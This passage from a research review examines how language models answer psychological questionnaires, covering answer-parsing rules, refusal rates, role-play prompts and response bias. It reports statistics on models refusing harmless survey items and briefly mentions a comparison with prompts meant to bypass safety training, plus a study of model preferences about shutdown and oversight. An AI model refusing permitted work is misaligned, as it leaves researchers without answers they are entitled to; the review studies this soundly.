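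The table below applies all five rules to invented outputs for an item rated from 0 to 10. A dash means no rating.

| Output | Correct reading | First number | Last number | After a marker | Only number on the scale | First number on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "7" | 7 | 7 | 7 | – | 7 | 7 |
| "52. Answer: 7" | 7 | – | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| "On a scale of 0 to 10, I would say 7" | 7 | 0 (wrong) | 7 | – | – | 0 (wrong) |
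| "7 out of 10" | 7 | 7 | 10 (wrong) | – | – | 7 |
| "Answer: 4. On reflection, 6." | 6 | 4 (wrong) | 6 | 4 (wrong) | – | 4 (wrong) |
| "0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10" | – | 0 (wrong) | 10 (wrong) | – | – | 0 (wrong) |
| "She is 52 and has 2 children." | – | – | 2 (wrong) | – | 2 (wrong) | 2 (wrong) |
| "n = 1024; return n[0]" | – | – | 0 (wrong) | – | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |

The marker rule makes only one mistake, but it also rejects a plain "7". Taking the first number on the scale produces a rating for all eight outputs, but five of these ratings are wrong, including three from outputs that contain no answer.

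A stricter combination works better on these examples. It removes any text that repeats the scale, such as "on a scale of 0 to 10" or "out of 10", then accepts an output only if exactly one number of any size remains and that number is on the scale. It reads three of the five real answers correctly and rejects every output that contains no answer. It also rejects the other two real answers, "52. Answer: 7" and the one that changes from 4 to 6, which a researcher could read by hand. It would still record a 2 from "She has 2 children."

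The marker rule becomes more useful if the prompt tells the model to use the marker. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes such a rule for mathematics problems in several languages. The program discards everything before a fixed answer phrase and takes the last number after it. It assumes that decimals are written with a full stop, which causes errors in languages that use a comma, such as German and French. On a rating scale, a German "4,5" lies between two points, but such a program may read it as two numbers, 4 and 5, and record one of them.

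Many answer-extraction programs try several patterns in a fixed order. The one in *ABCD* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, looks for the phrase "answer is", then for "answer:", then for the text of each option, and then takes the last sentence. If the model has not produced an answer, the program picks one at random. Random picks are right at a predictable rate on a knowledge test, but on a questionnaire they would raise coverage to 100% and hide every failure.

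### How much the choice of rule matters

The extraction rule can change which model ranks first. Jo and colleagues applied five such rules to the outputs of their five reasoning models. Qwen3-8B ranked first under a rule that required an exact phrase such as "answer is X", but the larger Qwen3-14B overtook it when the rule also accepted variations such as "X is the answer". The researchers marked an output wrong if the rule could not extract an answer from it, so a model could lose marks for its phrasing alone.

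Their unfinished outputs show what a loose rule does when there may be no answer to find. For each model, Jo and colleagues used the rule that had worked best on its outputs overall:

| Model | Rule looks for | Correct | Wrong | No answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | an answer phrase | 37.1% | 32.2% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | an answer phrase | 33.8% | 22.6% | 43.6% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | an answer phrase | 25.5% | 19.2% | 55.3% |
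| Qwen3-8B | a capital letter | 42.1% | 53.6% | 4.4% |
| R1-Llama-8B | a capital letter | 26.6% | 65.7% | 7.8% |

The models differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the pattern is what one would expect. Searching for any capital letter nearly always finds one, and more than half of the letters it finds are wrong. Researchers can catch these errors in a knowledge test by checking the answer key, but a questionnaire has no key, so misread ratings look the same as correctly read ones.

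Wang's comparison of the five number rules on rejected outputs from 15 experimental conditions is more reassuring, within limits. In Llama's third-person condition, 44,374 of the 196,067 rejected outputs (22.6%) contained a number on the scale. Accepting all of these would have raised coverage from 77.3% to 82.4% at most, and no number rule could have recovered an answer from the rest.

The study's main measure was how well the model reproduced differences between countries. For each item, Wang correlated the model's 30 country averages with those of the real survey, then took the median across items. In Llama's third-person condition, this median was .173 with the first-number rule and between .160 and .180 with the alternative rules. No rule changed the median by more than .013 in any of the 15 conditions. Two identical repeats of the experiment differed by .060 on a typical item, so the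 choice of rule mattered less than random variation between repeats.

This result has two limits. First, Wang applied the alternative rules only to outputs that the first-number rule had rejected. If Llama listed the scale as "0, 1, 2, 3", the first-number rule scored the output as 0, and it remained 0 throughout the comparison. The 77.28% is the share of outputs that the program could read, and some of those readings may be wrong.

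Second, occasional misreadings have little effect on a correlation between country averages, because each average combines up to 685 answers. A rule that lowered every country's average by the same amount would not change the correlation at all. Even so, the correlation for one item changed by .092 in a condition with very short personas. Misreadings can affect a personality score much more, because it may depend on ten answers or fewer from a single run.

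### Matching words to answer options

Many outputs name an option in words, so a program needs to match text as well as numbers. The pattern-matching program that Stroligo and colleagues tested splits each option into parts, such as "3" and "sometimes" for "3. sometimes", and looks for them in the output. Each part found adds a fraction to the option's score, and a full match scores 1 however long the option is. The program picks the option with the highest score, or marks the output as invalid if there is a tie or no match. For example, the output "The best response is 'sometimes 3'" contains both parts of "3. sometimes", so that option scores 1.

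Stroligo and colleagues compared it with trained classifiers, which were small language models of the BERT family that analyse text but do not write it. Most used RoBERTa, which has 125 million parameters. A classifier receives an output with one answer option at a time and estimates how likely the two are to match. To detect invalid outputs, one version included "none" as an additional option. The others marked an output as invalid if their estimates were spread too evenly over the options, measured as entropy. The classifiers were trained on more than 32,000 examples, most of them made by inserting answer options into template sentences.

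They tested every method on real outputs from three sources: the Regulatory Focus Questionnaire, the school science questions of ARC, and the harder academic questions of MMLU-Pro, which have up to ten options. The table gives the share of outputs on which each method agreed with the human annotators:

| Method | Regulatory Focus Questionnaire | ARC | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | .96 | .90 | .74 |
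| RoBERTa with a "none" option | .90 | .83 | .65 |
| RoBERTa with an entropy threshold (three versions) | .88–.89 | .86–.88 | .60–.62 |
| DistilRoBERTa with a "none" option | .96 | .60 | .59 |

Only DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of RoBERTa, matched the simple program on the questionnaire, and it did much worse on the other two sources.

Much of the gap comes from invalid outputs. The classifiers with an entropy threshold detected none of them on ARC or MMLU-Pro, although 22% of the MMLU-Pro outputs were invalid. Stroligo and colleagues had chosen the thresholds that gave the best results on the test data, which should have favoured these classifiers. The version with a "none" option also did poorly on questionnaire answers from the tiny Qwen 2.5-0.5B. Only 70% of these outputs were valid, and the classifier's accuracy on them was .70. A classifier would get the same score by classifying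 every valid answer correctly and assigning a rating to every invalid one. Pattern matching reached .96 on the same outputs.

The annotation guidelines also helped the pattern-matching program, because the annotators rejected paraphrases, as a program that compares words does. Stroligo and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers might do better under more lenient guidelines. They also discarded outputs on which the annotators disagreed, including 126 of about 600 from MMLU-Pro, so the test left out many of the hardest cases. Still, the evidence supports starting with pattern matching for a rating scale with short, distinct labels, since it needs no training and takes about a second.

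The hand-checked parser in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, which read free-text answers from ten commercial models, supports this. It made three errors in 127 outputs, an accuracy of 97.6%. The sample left out bare numbers, so they did not inflate this figure. Most of the annotated outputs were refusals or invalid answers, so the figure mainly shows that the parser could recognise a missing answer. Because the sample is small, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 7%.

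### Using a language model as the reader

Stroligo and colleagues did not test a large generative model, the kind that answers questionnaires, as a classifier. Such models can interpret paraphrases and long explanations that pattern matching cannot handle, and researchers now often use them to read outputs. The questionnaire software by Kreutner and colleagues offers this option as well as a JSON parser.

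Studies differ on whether pattern matching or a language model should take priority. *Promptception* (2025), which tested how models that handle images respond to different prompts, used pattern matching first and passed only the unclear outputs to GPT-4o mini. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) sent every output to the same model and used the pattern-matching result only when the model returned nothing. For a rating scale, the order in *Promptception* makes more sense, because a language model cannot read a bare "4" any better than a pattern can, and using a model for every output adds cost and a chance of error.

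The main danger in parsing these outputs is finding an answer where there is none. *Noise or Nuance* (2025) measured a similar problem in a task where a program had to extract facts from model outputs for a database. Pattern matching alone reached a precision of .268, which is the share of extracted facts that were correct. The researchers then added a language model to recover correct answers from outputs in which the patterns had found nothing. The share of correct facts that the system found rose only from .300 to .310, while precision fell to .101 because most of what the language model added was wrong. Rating scales are simpler, but the same problem arises because outputs that match no pattern are also the most likely to contain no answer.

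The reader therefore needs a way to report that an output has no answer. *xFinder* (2024), an early project that trained models specifically to extract answers, included "No valid answer" among the possible results. Without this option, the reader has to turn refusals and computer code into ratings.

This problem can arise in a method that Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, tested on political surveys. The model first answers freely, then assigns its own text to one of the permitted options. Because the software allows only valid options in the second step, a refusal in the first step still becomes an answer unless the list includes an option for refusals. When the researchers reworded or reversed the answer options, the larger models gave more consistent answers with this method than with most of the alternatives. But it took orders of magnitude more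 computing time than asking for an option directly.

A language model used to extract answers can also miss a revised answer. *LogicSkills* (2026) used a model to extract answers to logic problems and checked a sample of 100 extractions. In the one clear error, the extracting model missed that the answer had changed halfway through the output. The estimated accuracy was 98–99%, but a human reviewer examined only the five extractions that an earlier check had flagged and ten others, so some errors among the remaining 85 may have gone unnoticed.

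Jo and colleagues avoid extracting answers from long texts by asking the model to answer again. They give it the original question and its own reasoning, followed by "Answer:", and read the short reply. Each of the five models scored 1.2 to 5.0 percentage points higher with this method than with its best extraction rule. For 300 outputs on which the two methods disagreed, human readers sided with the new answer far more often than with the rule.

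With this method, as Jo and colleagues note, the new answer can differ from the one the model had already written. This matters more in a questionnaire than in a knowledge test. If a model first writes "I would say 2" and then replies "3", the 3 is a second answer, not a reading of the first. Researchers who use this method should save both answers and report how often they differ.

In Wang's third-person condition, more than three quarters of Llama's failed outputs contained no number on the scale, and most of the items had no verbal labels that the model could have used instead, so there was usually no rating to recover. A language model reading these outputs might have found a few ratings written as words, such as "seven", but the first-person prompt avoided nearly all of these failures.

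## Refusals, hedges and deflections

Many outputs contain no rating because the model declines to give one. Four invented answers to the item "I like to go to parties", on a scale from 1 to 5, show different ways of declining:

- flat refusal: "I can't answer this question."
- disclaimer: "As an AI, I don't go to parties."
- hedge: "Somewhere between 2 and 4, depending on the party."
- deflection: "Parties are a great way to meet people. Are you planning one?"

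A hedge such as "between 2 and 4" still gives some information, because it rules out both ends of the scale, and asking again may produce a single number. A deflection gives no hint of the rating. A disclaimer sometimes comes with a rating, as in "As an AI, I don't go to parties, so 1". That answer is usable, but the 1 means that the item does not apply, and it will be scored as a strong dislike of parties.

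Researchers cannot always tell a refusal from another kind of failure. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 11 psychological questionnaires in Russian to 22 models, and most of the missing answers came from two of them. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, had 17 missing answers because it refused on safety grounds or asked for more information about the user. DeepSeek-R1 had 53, which the researchers attribute to formatting because the model usually attempted the task, but they also write that it refused to answer the questionnaire on attachment styles.

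A refusal can also look like a valid rating. When Fedorinina and colleagues asked the models to explain their answers, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that it had no real self on which to base a preference and was not allowed to lie, so it had always chosen 1. If that explanation is right, a program that looks for refusals would have missed this refusal. The researchers warn, though, that such explanations may not reflect how a model arrived at its answers.

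### Why models decline harmless items

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AIPsychoBench*, attribute refusals and evasive answers to the training that follows pretraining. Developers train models to be objective and neutral to avoid misleading or offending users, but personality items call for a subjective preference. The paper's example item asks whether the respondent would rather make new friends at a party or talk to old ones. One sample output states that a virtual assistant has no personal preferences. Another praises both options at length and chooses neither.

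The wording of the items is a second cause. Psychologists wrote them for people, who have bodies, jobs and friends. The scales that Xie and colleagues collected cover interests in athletics, manual labour and religious activities. Even a model that readily takes sides could respond to an item about athletics with the objection that it has never played a sport.

Items written for models avoid this second problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduces 300 items about observable model behavior, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. The items use "I tend to" rather than "I feel". Contreras gave every item to each of 25 models 30 times, using a new conversation each time and requesting the answer in JSON. A program could read 99.96% of the outputs, and every model refused less than 0.1% of the time.

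Wording alone does not explain this, because Contreras also gave the models the BFI-44, an ordinary 44-item personality inventory for people, and the program could read almost all of their answers. With 25 models and 30 repeats, the two sets together require 258,000 answers. That almost exactly matches the reported total of 258,097, so the total must include the BFI-44. Only about 100 outputs were unreadable. Even if all of them were answers to the BFI-44, the program still read more than 99.6% of the 33,000 answers to that inventory. Human wording alone therefore does not make current models refuse. The request for JSON and the choice of newer models may both have helped, but Contreras did not vary the prompt, so we cannot tell from the study which mattered.

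Some prompts include instructions meant to prevent hedging. One prompt in *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) adds "If unsure, make your best guess" to a request for a bare rating. This probably reduces hedging, but researchers can no longer distinguish a guess from a firm answer.

### Role-play as a remedy

Xie and colleagues tried to prevent refusals by giving the model a role. They collected 21 rating scales with 777 items, divided into 112 subcategories such as empathy, neuroticism and fear of failure. They gave the items to six models, first without an introduction and then with a short one, in which they told the model that it was taking part in a psychological survey and should answer, as a respondent, from its "genuine feelings and thoughts". They set the temperature to zero, ran everything five times and averaged the results.

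The researchers used GPT-4o to check whether each rating agreed with its explanation, and removed the answers that were clearly invalid. The model was also one of the six being tested, and the paper reports no comparison of GPT-4o's judgements with those of human readers.

| Model | Valid answers without role-play | Valid answers with role-play | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.52% | 97.70% | 41.2 |
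| GPT-4o | 63.71% | 92.22% | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.94% | 77.91% | 28.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.26% | 96.33% | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.59% | 92.09% | 7.5 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 78.71% | 86.12% | 7.4 |
| Average | 70.12% | 90.40% | 20.3 |

Every model gave more valid answers with the role, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gave no valid answer to about 22% of the items, or roughly 170 of the 777. These models are at least a year and a half old, so the table is weak evidence of how often current ones refuse.

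The researchers compared the simple role with several prompts meant to bypass safety training. None of these prompts reached as high an average as the role did. Only one raised the average at all, and it shifted the scores about three times as much as the role did.

The simple role shifted scores too. For each subcategory, Xie and colleagues calculated

shift = sum of (score with role-play − score without) / (N × highest possible score)

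where N is the number of items with a valid answer in both conditions. The average was 3.3% for subcategories whose scores rose and 2.1% for those whose scores fell. On a scale from 1 to 5, a shift of 3.3% is about a sixth of a point. In 86 of the 112 subcategories the shift was below 4%. Xie and colleagues consider this reasonable, because people's scores also fluctuate and a model can vary a little even at temperature zero. They had five repeats, so they could have compared the shift with the variation between repeats of the same prompt, but they do not report that comparison.

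The formula can also understate the side effects because it adds up signed differences. If one item rises by a point and another falls by a point, the calculated shift is zero.

More seriously, N leaves out every item that the model answered only in its role. GPT-4 gave valid answers to 57% of the items without the role and to 98% with it, so the comparison for that model excludes about two fifths of the questionnaire. The small average shift on the other items does not show that the role left answers to the excluded items unaffected, and that effect cannot be measured because there are no answers without the role to compare with. Xie and colleagues concede that any introduction designed to raise the response rate will add some bias.

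Fedorinina and colleagues tested several prompts before their main study and kept the one with the fewest refusals and the most scorable answers. They chose it without looking at the scores, so they could not favour a prompt that produced an interesting personality, but they also did not check whether their prompt had changed the scores.

The effects of other roles have depended on the questionnaire, so a role that seems harmless on one may distort another. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models a one-sentence identity and then two surveys. The first has 18 rating-scale items on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. "You are an AI agent" and "You are a philosopher" had no effect on any of its four scores, and "You are a tax accountant" had only small effects. The second survey has 42 questions on which the model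 selects philosophical positions instead of giving a rating. The identities had larger effects on this survey, and the accountant identity changed more answers than the philosopher identity did.

A role can also cause refusals. A fourth identity was a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected this role in all 173 recorded outputs for the 18-item survey, replying that it was not such an accountant, although it answered all 18 items under the other three identities. The other models accepted the role. Personas built from real people's records could cause the same problem if a record contains something objectionable. If a program only counts missing ratings, these refusals would look like a problem with the items.

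### Can a refusal be the right answer?

If a model responds to the item "I like to go to parties" with "As an AI, I don't go to parties", its response is true. Any rating would be harder to defend, because the item assumes that the respondent has been to parties. If the questionnaire is meant to describe the model, the disclaimer is arguably the most accurate answer available, and a scoring rule that rejects it favours made-up ratings.

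A diagram in *AIPsychoBench* shows sample answers to an item about having tender, concerned feelings for people who are less fortunate. The answer marked as valid is a 6, with the explanation that the respondent has strong empathy and compassion. The answer marked as invalid is that an AI has no personal feelings. The first answer counts as valid because it contains a number. Whether language models have feelings is disputed, and nothing in the study suggests that the first answer is closer to the truth.

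With symptom questionnaires, a literally true rating can be more misleading than a refusal. A system without a body can truthfully report no physical symptoms, and that answer will count as good health. Fedorinina and colleagues found no symptoms of anxiety or depression in GPT-6-Luna's answers. This may reflect how OpenAI trained the model to describe itself, but it is not evidence of the kind of calm the questionnaire was written to measure.

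The opposing argument is that a model can behave consistently without having the experiences that an item mentions. It may tell users that it has no preference between new friends and old ones, yet recommend new friends whenever someone asks for advice. A refusal would then hide a real tendency that could affect many users. The role-play results give this argument some support, since GPT-4 answered almost every item after a short role-play introduction.

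An answer that a model gives only after the prompt is changed may describe an imagined person rather than reflect any tendency in the model. Fedorinina and colleagues collected explanations in which models often described their answers as those of a hypothetical, psychologically balanced individual. Limiting the output to valid ratings has the same weakness, because it prevents refusals without ensuring that the ratings reflect a tendency.

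Contreras tested whether models' questionnaire ratings match their behaviour. The study collected 2,500 responses to ordinary user requests, and 151 people rated 300 of them on the same five traits that the questionnaire measured. Across the 25 models, the average correlation between the questionnaire scores and the human ratings was .09. For guardedness, which includes refusing ambiguous requests, it was −.14, although the raters agreed fairly well about which models were cautious. Only verbosity showed a moderate correlation (.40), and this estimate is uncertain because it is based on 25 models. The models had answered practically every item, but their ratings were still not a good guide to their behaviour.

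This weakens the case for pressing a model until it gives a number. If a refusal might hide a tendency, it is better to look for that tendency in the model's behaviour, such as the advice it gives about parties. But giving the model a role is appropriate in a simulation of human respondents, because the role is part of the task.

### The question format changes the refusal rate

The most detailed recent count of refusals comes from a study of preferences, not from an agreement scale. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Jason Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as shutdown, repetitive work, human oversight and the loss of memory between conversations. The models did not rate statements. Hung asked about each outcome in five formats:

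- a choice between two described outcomes
- a task in which the model collects points but one option has a cost, which rises in numbered steps until the model stops taking the points
- the same task with the cost described in words
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth how much of another, called an exchange rate
- a prediction of which of two outcomes the model would choose

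Hung repeated everything five times at a temperature of 1.0, which took 11,400 calls. An open-ended interview took another 128, for a total of 11,528. The table leaves out the interview, which had no scorable answers.

| Model | Valid | Refusal | Hedge or deflection | Malformed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
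| GLM-5.2 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 91.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.3% | 18.4% | 3.6% | 14.7% | 0.0% |
| Hermes 3 70B | 37.1% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 54.3% | 5.8% |

About nine in ten refusals came from Claude Opus 4.8. Hermes had an even lower share of valid answers, but it rarely refused. Most of its failures were malformed outputs, and 32.4% of its outputs hit the length limit.

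Hermes and Llama 3.1-70B have the same base model and differ only in their later training. Their shares of valid answers differ by 54 percentage points, so later training can have a large effect on whether a model produces a usable answer. However, the comparison concerns malformed output far more than refusals, and it does not test whether training for neutrality makes models refuse.

The question format also affected how often models gave valid answers. Across all eight models, 92.3% of answers were valid when Hung described the cost in words, but only 71.9% were valid when the question asked for an exchange rate. Models refused 8.6% of the exchange-rate questions.

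Judging from the published percentages, most of those refusals came from Claude. A rate of 8.6% on 2,400 exchange-rate questions is about 206 refusals. The other seven models refused only about 27 questions in the whole study, so at least 179 of the 206 must have come from Claude. Claude therefore refused between 60% and 69% of its 300 exchange-rate questions, compared with only about 5% to 7% of its questions in the other four formats.

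Claude's overall refusal rate was 18.4%, but it usually refused to discuss its preferences when asked for exchange rates and seldom refused in the other formats. Researchers who used different formats would therefore have reported very different rates. Hung concludes that a refusal rate depends on both the model and the question format.

Before the main study, Hung gave each model 50 test questions and admitted any model that engaged with at least half. All eight passed, including Hermes, so this pilot did not reveal the problem. The threshold was low, and a model can engage with a question but still give an answer that no program can read.

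The format also affected the readable answers. Hung excluded three models with too many missing scores and compared how the other five ranked the 15 outcomes. Of the variation between the models' rankings, 87.6% changed with the format. Rewording a question to avoid refusals may therefore change what it measures. Agreement scales might be less sensitive, since their formats differ less from one another than a choice does from an exchange rate, but this can't be determined from Hung's data.

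### Refusals by topic

For rating scales, the best recent figures come from the European Social Survey. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie put 53 question wordings to ten commercial models, 20 times each, with default settings and no role. They report refusal rates for the full set and for the 45 questions left after they had dropped the eight mentioned earlier, and the rate for those eight follows from the two figures:

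| Model | All 53 questions | 45 questions kept | 8 questions dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 11.8% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 7.4% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% | 4.1% | 58% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning effort | 11.2% | 11.4% | 10% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium reasoning effort | 9.5% | 8.9% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5% | 5.0% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.6% | 0.4% | 28% |
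| DeepSeek V3 | 1.7% | 0.3% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.2% | 0.2% | 7% |
| Mistral Large | 0.8% | 0.4% | 3% |

These rates may include some invalid answers, because a chart of the same data groups the two together.

GPT-5.2 and Mistral Medium 3.5 with high reasoning effort have almost the same overall rate, but their refusals follow different patterns. GPT-5.2 refused more than half the time on the eight dropped questions and rarely on the others. Mistral's refusals were spread over the whole survey, and it gave a valid answer all 20 times on only 17 of the 45 remaining questions. Asking Mistral again will usually produce an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused seven questions every time, so repeating them does not help, and whole topics are missing from its answers.

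Some of the concentration in the table comes from how the questions were selected, since each was dropped because some model had always refused it. But Wightman and colleagues also observed that models from different developers tended to refuse the same questions, which the selection cannot explain. Training for neutrality is a plausible reason for this overlap, since several of the questions are controversial.

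The dropped questions include the two that human respondents most often left unanswered: where they stood between left and right (14.9%) and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work (13.2%). A survey can still describe the population using the 85% of people who answer, but a model that never answers provides no data to analyse.

In the table, the refusal rate fell from 12.2% to 4.6% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, but rose from 8.5% to 20.8% between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Newer models therefore do not always refuse less often, and a researcher who replaces a model with its successor during a study needs to measure the refusal rate again.

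Whether a model refuses a questionnaire can depend on the conversation that precedes it. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 talk to each other for 60 turns and then gave the model the 42 questions of their worldview survey. Haiku declined all 42 with the dialogue still in its context but answered all of them without it. In one refusal, it wrote that the conversation had established that it had no privileged access to the truth about its own nature, so it would not pretend to be certain. That reason would have applied equally in a fresh chat, so it is hard to treat either the refusals or the answers as the model's settled position.

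## Constant answers, one-sided answers and scales read backwards

Counting missing answers does not detect constant answering. Five models in the study by Meyer and colleagues gave constant answers: the 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, SmolLM3-3B, Ministral 8B and TildeOpen-30b. Most are small, but TildeOpen has 30 billion parameters.

The procedure may have made constant runs more likely. The software limited open models to the permitted answers, so a model that would otherwise have written something unreadable still had to give a rating. The temperature was zero, so the software always recorded the most probable rating. Suppose a model gives "4" a probability of 60% for "I worry about things" and 40% for "I keep my cool", and every other rating is less likely in both cases. The item affects the probabilities, but the recorded answer is 4 both times. A constant run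 therefore does not prove that the model ignored the items altogether.

### Long runs and repeated patterns

Survey researchers use the longstring index, which Johnson introduced in 2005, to detect constant answering in people. The index is the length of the longest run of identical answers, so the answers 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 2 have a longstring of 3. If a questionnaire mixes forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in random order, an attentive person should rarely give the same answer many times in a row.

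A careless person who alternates between 1 and 2 gets a longstring index of only 1. Welz and Alfons therefore extended the index to repeated patterns. For a given pattern length, their algorithm assigns each answer the length of the longest repeating stretch it belongs to, or 1 if it belongs to none. In the series 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, 4, 5, 4, with a pattern length of two, the first four and last four answers each get the value 4, and the three in the middle get 1. The algorithm repeats this for every pattern length up to the number of points on the scale and keeps the highest value for each answer.

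Welz and Alfons combined this measure with a measure of inconsistency and tested the combined method on simulated respondents who began a 300-item questionnaire attentively and then became careless. The method detected almost all of those who switched to a single number or a repeated pattern, but it missed more than half of those who switched to random answers, unless the switch came late in the questionnaire.

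The pattern measure is useful when a language model answers a whole questionnaire in one output, because a series such as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 may mean the model is repeating the scale. The measure is less useful when each item has its own chat. Neither index can detect a mild bias, such as rating forward-keyed items a little above 4 and reverse-keyed items a little below it. Detecting that requires comparing the two kinds of item.

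### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues treat each answer as the sum of a trait, a bias and random noise:

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale and θ is the respondent's position on the trait. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias b is how many points too high or too low the respondent's answers are, regardless of the item's content.

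Over many items the noise averages out. Setting k to +1 gives the average forward-keyed answer, F, and setting it to −1 gives the average reverse-keyed answer, R:

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

The trait has opposite signs in the two equations and the bias has the same sign. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

θ = m + (F − R) / 2

b = (F + R) / 2 − m

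Some invented respondents on a scale from 1 to 5, where m is 3, show how this works:

| Respondent | F | R | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person whose answers follow the content | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| A model that always answers 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 |
| A model that always answers 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| A model with a weak trait and a strong bias | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | +0.8 |

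Both models that give constant answers get a trait score of exactly 3. The last model could pass a check for constant answers. It could also pass Ai and colleagues' check for one-sided answers if a few of its answers fell below the midpoint. Its bias is still twice as large as the distance between its trait score and the midpoint.

The equations also give the effect of bias on an ordinary score. After rescoring, forward-keyed items average θ + b and reverse-keyed items average θ − b. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the score is

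score = θ + (1 − 2p)b

The bias cancels on a balanced scale, where p is one half, but goes entirely into the score on an all-forward scale. The last model in the table would score 4.2 with only forward-keyed items and 2.6 with only reverse-keyed items. One researcher could report a very neurotic model and another a rather calm one, although the model's tendencies were the same.

This simple model of how people and machines answer assumes that the bias adds the same number of points to every answer, which is impossible for an answer already at the end of the scale. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves out any tendency to choose the extremes or the midpoint.

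### How models differ from people

Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO-300 inventory to 46 open and 10 proprietary models, with each item in a fresh chat. They compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Between 40% and 60% of the inventory's items for each trait are reverse-keyed.

For each trait, they correlated F and R across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F have a low R, so the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, F and R rise together, so the correlation is positive. More exactly, the covariance of F and R equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait.

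| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models, without the constant answerers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | +.63 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | +.57 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | +.74 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | +.55 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | +.59 | −.82 |

The signs are opposite for every trait, and leaving out the constant answerers does not change that. The ten proprietary models had weaker positive correlations, but ten are too few for a firm conclusion.

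The share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias is (1 + ρ) / 2, where ρ is the correlation. This share is 81–90% for the models, or roughly 78–87% without the constant answerers, and 9–16% for people. These percentages are calculated from the correlations, so they are not separate evidence.

A bias share of 90% means that bias accounts for 90% of the variance between respondents, not 90% of each answer. The share therefore also depends on how much respondents differ in the trait. Suppose bias has a standard deviation of 0.3 points among both people and models. If the trait has a standard deviation of 0.6 points among people but only 0.15 among models, the bias share is 20% for people and 80% for models. In the real data, the models did cluster near the midpoint of each trait, which raises their bias share.

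For the proprietary models, the size of the bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice as large on openness and extraversion, and was in between on neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues also compared the models with the average of all the people and found the models consistently more biased. They prefer this comparison because averaging removes random noise from the human answers. But averaging also cancels the biases of individuals who lean in opposite directions, so the average looks less biased than most people are.

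Larger models were only slightly less biased. Among the open models, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the correlation between size and the strength of the bias ranged from −.14 to −.25 and was not statistically significant for any trait. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones overall, but the difference was significant only for agreeableness and neuroticism.

The bias was stronger on questionnaires and tasks about risk-taking (average strength 0.51) than on the personality inventory (0.30). Meyer and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain more about personality tests and how people answer them.

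### Why biased answers look reliable

Bias can also raise Cronbach's alpha, even if each model in a panel repeats one number for every item. The table below shows how the alpha of such a panel depends on how many items are reverse-keyed on a ten-item scale from 1 to 5. The models differ in which number they repeat, and the alphas come from the standardised formula.

| Reverse-keyed items | Score of a model that always answers 4 | Average correlation between items | Alpha |
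|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3.8 | .60 | .94 |
| 2 | 3.6 | .29 | .80 |
| 3 | 3.4 | .07 | .42 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −.07 | −1.67 |
| 5 | 3.0 | −.11 | undefined |

Reverse-keying two items out of ten is not enough to keep alpha low when the answers do not depend on the items. Alpha is still .80, which most researchers would accept.

Real models follow this pattern closely. Meyer and colleagues added 24 instruments on risk preference to the five personality scales, for a total of 29. The added instruments, which 1,507 people had answered, included questionnaires and choices between gambles. The share of reverse-keyed items across the 29 instruments ranged from zero to one half. For gambles, the equivalent of reverse keying is labelling the risky option "A" in some problems and "B" in others.

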